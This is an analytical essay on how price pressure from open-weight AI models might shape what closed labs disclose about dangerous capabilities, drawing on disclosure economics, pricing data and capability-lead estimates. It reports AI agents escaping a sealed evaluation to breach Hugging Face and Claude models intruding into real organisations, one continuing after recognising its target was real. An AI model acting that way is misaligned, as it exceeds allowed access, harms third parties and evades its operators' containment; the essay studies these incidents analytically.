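# How competition from cheap open-weight models shapes what AI labs disclose about dangerous capabilities

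## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs, the companies that build advanced AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. A model that can find unknown flaws in software could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, but it could also help the hospital's engineers fix those flaws first. A report that a model is dangerous is therefore also evidence that it is powerful, which may encourage customers to buy it and regulators to intervene.

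The overlap extends to individual test scores. CyberGym is a benchmark that measures how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that CyberGym results appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos 5. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In October 2026, a version of the same benchmark was used as buying advice for businesses. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, told VentureBeat's business readers that a new Chinese model had climbed from 58% to 95% on it, in a table with a column for "competitive significance".

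Critics and politicians respond differently to warnings about AI. When a lab warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. But after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Ted Cruz, a loud advocate of beating China in AI, said guardrails were needed. Because Coxon was leaving the company rather than selling its products, the episode is evidence of how Washington receives warnings, but not of why companies issue them.

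Labs also face pressure on price. Anyone can now download models that trail the best commercial ones by a few months, and many companies sell access to them for a fraction of what the leading labs charge. A lab that charges more needs differentiation, meaning a reason for buyers to pay more than the price of the cheapest adequate substitute. Evidence that a model is alarmingly powerful might give buyers that reason, but evidence that it behaves in alarming ways might drive them away. The question is whether price pressure leads labs to publicise alarming findings, to hold them back, or to publicise some kinds and hold back others.

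### Open-weight and closed models

A language model is built from a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can produce humanlike text (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A closed lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, sells access to its best models and keeps their weights on private servers. Customers use the models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. The maker of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model.

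Open-weight is a looser condition than open-source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Developers can also release weights without publishing safety tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) pointed out that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some makers have since published more. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced at launch that it had removed cybersecurity material from the training data because it meant to release the weights. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), this lowered the model's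 score on Moonshot's own test of writing software attacks from 90.5% to 81.0%. The scores publicize the precaution, but buyers and attackers can also see from them that the model kept most of the skill.

On 3 December 2026 the highest-scoring closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Most of its strongest open-weight competitors are also Chinese, including models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Alibaba and Zhipu. The American companies OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families but reserve their most capable systems for paid services. Amazon, after years of releasing closed models of its own, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) attributes the change to the mediocre performance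 of those closed models and to fiercer competition among open ones. If that is right, open-weight competition can change what a company releases, but this doesn't establish whether it also changes what the company discloses about dangerous capabilities.

Open-weight models are cheap because many companies can sell access to them. Only a closed lab and its chosen partners can sell access to a closed model, so the lab sets the price. Once a model's weights are public, any company with suitable chips can host it, and all the hosts offer customers much the same thing. Since none of them paid to train the model, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it, which is mostly hardware and electricity. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in late July 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft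 Foundry* (2026) reported that by 30 July customers of Microsoft's cloud could already use K3 through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Moonshot had its own reason to welcome such hosts, because three days after K3's launch it had run short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers.

Some open-weight licences restrict who may host a model commercially. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets people run, modify and sell the model free of charge, but a company that sells access to models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost all cloud platforms that sell such access already exceed that threshold. Huxiu reported in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) that Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30% of revenue from hosts such as Microsoft. Hosts that pay such a royalty would have to cover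 it in their prices, along with their running costs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash remain under the MIT licence, which requires no such payment.

When a closed lab reports that its newest model can do something dangerous, it is also warning that an open-weight model may be able to do the same a few months later, with nobody supervising it. Nobody can recall weights after release, and users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data), as Özcan and colleagues stress.

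### Skill, misbehaviour and how a lab finds out

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. Attacks on the Firefox web browser are one example. Firefox's programmers publish security fixes in its public code before users receive the update, and an attentive reader can tell from a fix where the flaw is. In October 2026, a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page showed that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI is an independent research group, and no closed lab was involved in the finding.

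A loss-of-control finding is evidence that a model deceives, evades oversight or acts outside its instructions, rather than evidence that it is skilled. In July 2026 OpenAI gave an agent, a model working through many steps on its own, a cybersecurity test inside a sealed environment. The agent broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and data. Headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in an interview for Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, saying that the agent had pursued the task it was given, and cheated. Woodward objects to the suggestion of rebellion, but a model can leave the space its operators meant it to stay in without rebelling.

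When OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, it admitted a failure of containment and vouched for the technology's strength at the same time. It called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. It also argued that models with such skills could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's description of the breach was also fair, since the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and readers can seldom infer a company's motive from wording alone.

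Labs learn about dangerous capabilities partly from their own tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic runs these exercises without the safeguards in its customers' versions, to measure what the underlying model can do. Labs also learn from incidents. Hugging Face reported a break-in the week before OpenAI named its own models as the cause. Outside evaluators provide further evidence. Irregular builds and helps run test environments for Anthropic, and OpenAI (2026) brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved in the breach.

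A lab can also have a finding in its records without knowing it. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched records of 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, although the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the newest of the three stopped. The earliest incident was in April, but neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything before the July search. Suppression therefore has to include not looking for a finding, as well as not publishing it, publishing it late, or publishing it too vaguely to use.

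### The channels of disclosure

A lab can disclose a finding through several channels, which differ in their readers and legal exposure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any channel. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The table shows what else applies to each channel.

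| Channel | Main readers | What a false statement risks, beyond the Californian rule |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Researchers, journalists, regulators, large customers' security staff | Action for deceptive practices if it misleads customers |
| Launch post | Customers, developers, the press | The same, as advertising |
| Research paper | Other researchers | Retraction and lost reputation; seldom a legal penalty |
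| Incident report | Victims, security specialists, the press | Contradiction by the victim; lawsuits |
| Report to a regulator | Officials, often in confidence | Fines under EU law; a knowing lie to a US federal agency is a crime |
| Prospectus (Form S-1), which a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public | Investors and their lawyers | Shareholders can sue over material errors and omissions without proving intent |
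| Executive interview | The general public, politicians | Little, unless it misleads investors, who must then prove intent or recklessness |

The law punishes material omissions in a prospectus as well as falsehoods. In a launch post or an interview, a company can usually stay silent about a risk legally, as long as the omission doesn't make what it does say misleading.

The channel also affects how much readers learn. Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face's account of the July breach ran to 23 pages, while OpenAI published a seven-point update alongside it and promised more after an internal review. OpenAI had contributed to the longer document, so the contrast does not show that it was hiding anything, but it does show how much a victim with its own records and website can add. Most people learn about an incident report second-hand, and in blunter language. Anthropic's title referred to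 "real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations", while Chan Ho-him's account for the Associated Press said that models had "hacked into three other organizations".

### Three hypotheses

The publicising hypothesis is that closed labs under price pressure advertise alarming findings of every kind as proof that their models are worth more than cheap ones. The suppression hypothesis is that the same pressure makes them withhold alarming findings, because disclosure may lose them customers, cause legal trouble or reveal secrets, and they are less able to withstand such harm. The selection hypothesis is that they advertise findings of dangerous skill and play down embarrassing ones, especially findings about loss of control.

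All three could be wrong. Labs also disclose because the law requires it, because their staff believe the warnings, or because they are watching one another. July 2026 shows how hard these causes are to separate. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and released its weights ten days later. Within the same fortnight, OpenAI and Anthropic published the most alarming incident reports the industry had yet produced. Anthropic named OpenAI's announcement as the reason for its search, although the dates alone might suggest a link to Kimi K3. Its report also listed how its case differed from OpenAI's, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's fidelity to what its makers intend. This looks like rivalry between closed labs, or a norm spreading among them. The report counts against outright suppression, since the victims Anthropic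 had reached did not know they had been attacked. Its careful framing is consistent with selection, but equally consistent with an honest engineering judgement.

Better evidence would come from comparisons that hold more constant. If labs disclose selectively, a single system card should report the model's skills precisely and in the headline, but describe its misbehaviour vaguely and late in the document. If open-weight competition is the cause, disclosure should change when a strong free substitute appears, and change most for the products that the substitute threatens. If closed rivals are the cause, disclosure should change after their announcements instead. Comparing how a company describes the same risk in a launch post and in a prospectus can show what it says when errors become expensive. Internal messages released in a lawsuit or by a departing employee would be direct evidence of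 motive, but they are rare.

Suppression is the hardest of the three to test because researchers can't count findings that a lab has successfully withheld. A withheld finding comes to light only when a victim, an outside evaluator or a later search finds it, as Anthropic's did after three months.

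## How open-weight models press on prices, and how long a lead lasts

Competition among hosts can hold an open-weight model's price far below what a closed lab charges. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) argues that the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for R1, the Chinese model that upset stock markets in January 2025. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview, its nearest equivalent.

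Companies with large AI bills then send repetitive, well-defined jobs to the open model and keep the closed one for jobs that the open model gets wrong. The closed lab can charge extra only for these hard jobs, and some of them become routine with every better open model. Closed labs respond by making new kinds of work possible, which leaves open models in what Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, calls "perpetual catch-up".

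Customers who never switch to an open-weight model can also benefit, because they can point to its price when they negotiate. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored Chinese prices since early 2025, even for users who stayed with other suppliers. The analyst Patience (2026) wrote in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". The argument is plausible but hard to test, because prices would fall without customers visibly switching.

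### Prices in 2026

*Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web in July, compared prices for a million tokens of output, or about 750,000 words. Anthropic charged $50 for its Fable model, and DeepSeek charged 87 cents for V4-Pro. The table adds July prices collected by Taboga and October prices from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

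| Model | Weights | Date | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | July | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | July | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | July | $25 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | $15 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | July | $6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | July | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | October | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | October | $10 |
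| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open from 4 November | October | $10 |

Between July and October, OpenAI cut the output price of its Sol models by two thirds, Moonshot cut the price of its best model by a third, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by a fifth. By October, the strongest open-weight model cost the same as one of OpenAI's closed models. The very large discounts are on models at least a step below the best. DeepSeek charged about $0.14 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, while Anthropic charged $4 for Opus 5.5, according to Tencent News' *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事* (2026).

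Prices per token can also exaggerate a discount, because some models use far more tokens per answer than others. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, roughly twice the median. K3's price per output token was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Taboga calculated that running the whole set cost only 29% less with K3. Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, ran the same tests for about a quarter of K3's cost, though it scored lower.

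The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of closed and open-weight models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, but they show that the discount can be as steep for a dangerous capability as for office work.

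Over a longer period, the price of cheap models has fallen faster than the price of the best ones. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted curves to 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. Models costing under $0.50 per million input tokens halved in price about every 1.1 years and those between $0.50 and $5 about every 1.55 years, while those above $5 followed no clear trend. The mechanism predicts this pattern, but part of it comes from Du's method. A model whose successor costs less than $5 drops out of the top group, so that group can never show a large fall. The curves also fit loosely. Even in the cheapest group, time accounts for only 19% of the variation in price.

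### What buyers have done

The American telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. In January, the dating company Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has begun sending some requests from ordinary users to open-weight models. Vinay Kuruvila, its chief technology officer, considers the best closed models good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. Once an open model is that good, Tinder will have little reason to pay more for a closed one for most of its work.

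These are large users with unusually big bills. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in businesses, outside a few areas such as highly regulated industries. SmartBear, a software company, was still working out which requests it could move to open-weight models to save money. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC called the subject one of clients' top three topics of conversation, but did not see them using the models at scale.

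Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many models through one account, suggest much faster change. Tencent News reported that by mid-September, developers there had used Chinese models more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. But people who use OpenRouter have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, and usage is a poor guide to spending when one model costs thirty times as much as another. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that developers used closed models for high-value work and open models for high-volume, cheaper work. It found almost no relation between price and usage across models, and concluded that closed labs keep their pricing power for important tasks. But comparing models doesn't show how customers would react to a price change, because expensive models also tend to be better.

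Large companies have practical reasons not to switch models. They must first repeat security reviews and rewrite the processes they built around their current one. Taboga adds that, along with the model, they often buy a contract they trust, enough computing capacity, and software that already fits their other tools. But they pay by use, and many of Anthropic's big customers have no long-term contract, according to its prospectus. They could move one kind of task at a time to another model without cancelling anything.

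### How long a lead lasts

A closed lab's premium depends on its capability lead, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match what a closed model can do. Raschka calculated this lead from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. The lead then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, it was 177 days. Labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

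Other measures show longer leads. On its own general index, Epoch AI found an average lead of four months between January 2026 and its analysis that spring. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lead of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the lead measured on public tests may be shorter than the real one.

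In October Epoch AI estimated that closed models led open-weight ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model at the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

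Much of the difference between three months and six to seven may come from when each estimate was made. Epoch published its estimate in mid-October, before K3.1 Pro's weights were available. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. Unless another open model had overtaken Kimi K3 by mid-October, Raschka's method would also have put the overall lead at almost six months at that point.

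The lead also depends on the type of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tests of individual hacking skills. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it ran few simulations and could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. GLM-5.3's results in August were also uneven. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

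Closed models had also improved suddenly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and open developers needed time to match them. They have since closed much of the gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, and Moonshot had deliberately weakened its model's ability to write attacks. So when a closed lab announces a new hacking skill, only closed labs will probably offer it for the next four to seven months.

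### What financial markets made of open releases

If investors thought open-weight models would take profits from closed labs, asset prices might move when one was released. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studies 47 model releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It tracks bond yields, the annual return investors get from lending to a government or company, from 15 business days before each release to 15 after. Because many of these periods overlap, it uses a regression to estimate an effect for each day of the period, separately for open and closed releases. Adding up the daily effects gives the total movement in yields relative to their usual trend.

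Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around releases of open-weight ones. The difference was statistically strong and held up in most checks, including comparisons with randomly chosen dates, although the rise around open-weight releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. Whether a model's weights were open explained the pattern better than its score or its distance from the best model did.

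That striking result is weak evidence about closed labs' prices, because long-term bond yields reflect expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing across the whole economy. Share prices are more relevant, but the findings on them were imprecise. American technology shares did somewhat worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but many of the differences were not significant, and some vanished or reversed over the full period. The method also depends on release dates being unrelated to other causes of market movements. The sample leaves out Moonshot and Zhipu, which made the leading open-weight models of 2026.

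Taboga studied how markets moved around Kimi K3's launch. Over three days in July, Zhipu's shares fell 35% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese lab, fell 17%. Contracts that track the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 1.8%, respectively. Company results, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran coincided with these declines, so nobody can say how much of them K3 caused. Still, the pattern suggests that investors expected a strong open-weight model to hurt other open-weight labs more than the leading closed ones.

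### How much of the pressure comes from open weights

Closed labs' revenue is growing quickly, which is the obvious objection to the claim that they are under severe competitive pressure. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second, according to Patience. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion and was growing at a similar rate. Pejic also cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to language models through APIs.

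Sellers can grow fast while prices fall if customers use many more tokens. The average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 by early October, Tencent News reported. At the lower price, a seller needs to sell about 70% more tokens to earn the same revenue. The average can fall without any price cut because customers are also switching to cheaper models. Flagship models' share of business tokens dropped from 53% in August to 45%. But many of the cheaper models are closed ones from the same labs. Google's new work agent chooses between its own Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job, so when customers mix models, closed labs are partly competing with each other.

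The dates of the autumn price cuts suggest that Anthropic's 20% cut on Opus was more a response to OpenAI than to Moonshot. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September at half its previous price. In the week of 7 to 13 September, developers on OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not reach Amazon's cloud, one of Anthropic's most important sales channels, until 18 September. The customers Anthropic lost that month went to OpenAI first. OpenAI may have been responding to Kimi K3, which had appeared in July at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but no source documents OpenAI's reasons.

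The causes of earlier price falls are just as hard to separate. Du found that prices began falling faster in May 2024 and linked the change to the launches, around that time, of DeepSeek's open-weight V2, priced at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Du also attributes almost all of the long-run fall in costs to better software and model design. A lab whose costs fall can cut its prices without pressure from rivals, though it would have less reason to do so if it had no competition.

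Open-weight models are the main reason that routine AI work is cheap. The price differences are too large for competition among closed labs to explain, and companies such as AT&T and Tinder have said they switched because of cost. The evidence that open weights lowered the price of the best models is much weaker, because a closed competitor was usually at least as close in ability as an open one, sometimes as cheap, and easier for a large company to buy. Both kinds of competition were getting tougher in September 2026, so the timing alone of any change in what labs disclosed that month cannot show which kind mattered.

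## The economics of news that is good and bad at once

A report of a dangerous capability can set a closed lab's model apart from cheap open-weight ones, but it can also help a rival, alarm a regulator or be cited in a lawsuit. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when sellers reveal what they know about their products. Their baseline is a case in which a seller can hide almost nothing.

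### Unravelling

Suppose five labs run the same test on their new models, and the results show that the models are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a buyer. Buyers know these five values but not which lab has which model. If no lab publishes its result, buyers will pay the average, $60. The labs with the $100 and $80 models publish because they can then charge more. Buyers now know that the other three models are worth $40 on average, so the lab with the $60 model has a reason to publish too. The last two models are worth $30 on average, so the lab with the $40 model also publishes, and buyers can infer that the remaining lab has the $20 model.

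Buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, so nearly every seller with verifiable news discloses it. This result is called unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, set out the argument. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

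A score on a well-known benchmark nearly fits the theory. Security companies know that a high CyberGym score is good, outsiders can run similar tests once the model is on sale, and publishing one number takes almost no effort. A lab that leaves the score out of its launch post gives customers reason to assume it is low.

Price pressure from open-weight models can change what labs disclose only where unravelling fails. If unravelling worked for all dangerous capabilities, labs would already be disclosing nearly everything they found.

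### Why a lab can still keep quiet

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive, as the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing costs each of the five labs the equivalent of $25 per sale. The labs with the $100 and $80 models still publish. The lab with the $60 model would keep only $35 if it published, but it can charge $40 as one of three silent labs, so it stays quiet and buyers can no longer tell a middling model from a poor one.

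In economics, a proprietary cost is the loss a firm suffers when rivals, regulators or litigants use information it has disclosed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on transparency rules, acknowledged that openness may reveal vulnerabilities and weaken a company's competitive advantage, but argued that careful design can keep such losses small. A lab's loss depends on how much it publishes. A single score reveals little, whereas a description of how the lab got a model to chain several software flaws into one attack could help other developers and criminals.

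Buyers also have to know that the seller has something to tell them. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers can otherwise withhold bad news. Suppose each of the five labs has only an even chance of having run the test. A silent lab may then be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the test. Buyers allow for both possibilities and will pay about $51 for a silent lab's model. Labs that found their models to be worth $40 or $20 therefore get a better price by staying silent, because buyers can't tell them from labs that ran no test.

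*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies the same reasoning to hazardous products. In its model, a firm can pay to find out how harmful its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes reassuring results and withholds bad ones. Customers are suspicious when the firm publishes nothing, but they buy only slightly less because it may not have tested. If the law requires the firm to publish whatever it finds, the firm tests less because it can no longer hide a bad result. Either rule can leave the public better off, depending on whether the added disclosure outweighs the lost testing.

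A government could avoid this problem by also dictating the tests, but regulators rarely know enough to specify them fully. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A rule for AI labs could have the same gap, because it can require tests for hacking and biological weapons but not for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's overlooked break-ins show why silence is hard to interpret. Before the company's July search, outsiders had no way to know that it had no finding to hide.

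A lab can also make claims that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such claims, known as cheap talk, carry information only if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's. Almost any lab wants buyers to think its next model is powerful, so buyers learn very little from an executive's statement alone that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell. They learn more if the lab lets outsiders use the model, or names flaws in real software that the software's makers can confirm. An admission that could bring lawsuits is also easier to believe, although OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach shows that an admission can make a product look impressive.

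Most system cards mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which studies how hidden information affects AI markets, notes that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. They can also delay bad news or make it hard to follow. Buyers punish only the omissions they notice, and few readers will notice one missing test among dozens.

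A dangerous capability is good news to some readers and bad news to others. Suppose a lab says nothing about its model's hacking skill, and everyone concludes that the skill is modest. Security companies lose interest in the model, but regulators worry less. A lab that fears regulation more than it values those customers gains from silence, even if the test result is verifiable and free to publish. The usual unravelling argument, that sellers disclose verifiable information to avoid being underestimated, doesn't apply to such a lab because it assumes that being underestimated hurts the seller.

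### What competition does to disclosure in theory

Economists have not found a general rule for how competition affects disclosure. Darrough (1993) found that the effect depends on the kind of competition and the kind of information, so some firms gain by hiding what they know and others by sharing it.

It matters whether rivals are already in a market or might enter it. *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) analyses an established firm whose news reaches both investors and a possible entrant. Good news raises the firm's value but also makes the market look worth entering. The firm can protect itself by saying nothing if entry is expensive, but if entry is cheap, the rival will probably come anyway. A firm with bad news then wants to publish it to deter the rival, and a firm with good news has less to lose by disclosing it. On this reasoning, easier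 entry produces more disclosure.

*Potential competition and quality disclosure* describes the opposite case, in which an established firm chooses its level of quality and may hide it because an entrant that knows it can expect a higher profit. The two arguments differ over what the entrant would do if the firm disclosed nothing. Open-weight developers were already testing their own models for hacking skill in 2026, and Moonshot published its scores. A closed lab therefore can't keep such developers out by concealing that the skill exists, though it may slow them down by concealing how it trained the model.

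Price competition gives firms another reason to be vague. Economic theory predicts that sellers will disclose their quality if doing so is free, but *Competition and Disclosure* (Board 2009) showed that under competition, sometimes only high-quality firms disclose. Price competition is strongest between products that buyers see as nearly the same, so a firm close to its rival in quality may prefer to leave buyers guessing. A closed lab only slightly ahead of a cheap open-weight model has a similar reason to avoid a precise comparison. It might describe a new skill as unprecedented and leave out the open-weight model's score.

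Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce disclosure even if nobody released an open-weight model. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) compared two competing firms with the same two firms acting as a cartel, and found that the cartel would be expected to disclose more.

### Evidence from other industries

In 2010 Li tested whether potential entrants and existing rivals affect company forecasts of profits and investment differently. Firms facing more potential entrants issued more forecasts, while firms facing more existing rivals issued fewer. Firms facing more competition also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because they were less optimistic about their profits. These patterns were weaker among industry leaders.

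If the result carried over to AI, its effect on disclosure would depend largely on whether open-weight developers count as existing rivals or potential entrants. They are existing rivals in office work and coding, where customers can already switch to them. They are potential entrants for a few months in a new kind of hacking that only closed models can do. A lab might then talk more about the new skill and less about everything else. But Karuna (2010), in *Discussion of The impact of product market competition*, called Li's findings inconclusive because each measure of competition could reflect both existing rivals and potential entrants. For example, an industry that needs expensive factories is hard to enter and also likely to have few existing firms.

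Cuts in import tariffs make a cleaner test because they expose firms to more competition at a known time. *Product Market Competition and Managerial Disclosure of Earnings Forecasts* (Huang, Jennings and Yu, 2017) compares how often American firms forecast their annual earnings before and after large cuts in US tariffs, with firms that had no similar cuts as a control group. Firms newly exposed to imports issued significantly fewer forecasts. The drop was larger where imports rose more and where a forecast was likely to be more useful to competitors.

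Earnings forecasts are very different from safety tests, but in *Product Market Competition and Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures*, Ryou, Tsang and Wang found a similar pattern in social responsibility reports, which are more like system cards. After tariff cuts, firms became less likely to publish separate reports of this kind, published them less often and made them shorter.

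Cheap imports, like cheap open-weight models, give customers a less expensive substitute, often from abroad. The tariff studies are therefore the best evidence from outside AI that price pressure makes companies disclose less, and they support the suppression hypothesis. They apply less well to findings that help sell a product. Competitors can learn from an earnings forecast which markets are profitable, but the forecast gives customers no reason to buy anything. A report of a new hacking skill may both show competitors where the profitable markets are and attract customers. Firms under pressure may also cut their social-responsibility reports to save money rather than to hide anything.

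### An illustrative break-even model

A simple model shows how these forces might combine. It is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates for any real lab. Suppose a closed lab finds that its new model can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can do yet. Publicising the finding pays if

b × G × T > K

where b is the chance that buyers believe the report, G is the extra profit per month if they do, T is the capability lead in months, and K is the cost of disclosing. The lead matters because buyers have little reason to pay extra for a skill once a cheap model has it too.

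If b is 0.5, G is $40 million and K is $100 million, each month of lead is worth $20 million and the lab breaks even at 5 months. With a 3-month lead, it expects to gain $60 million, less than the $100 million cost, so it stays quiet. With a 6.5-month lead, it expects to gain $130 million, so it publicises the finding. The 3-month lead is close to the overall lead in early December 2026, and the 6.5-month lead is close to the October estimate for cybersecurity.

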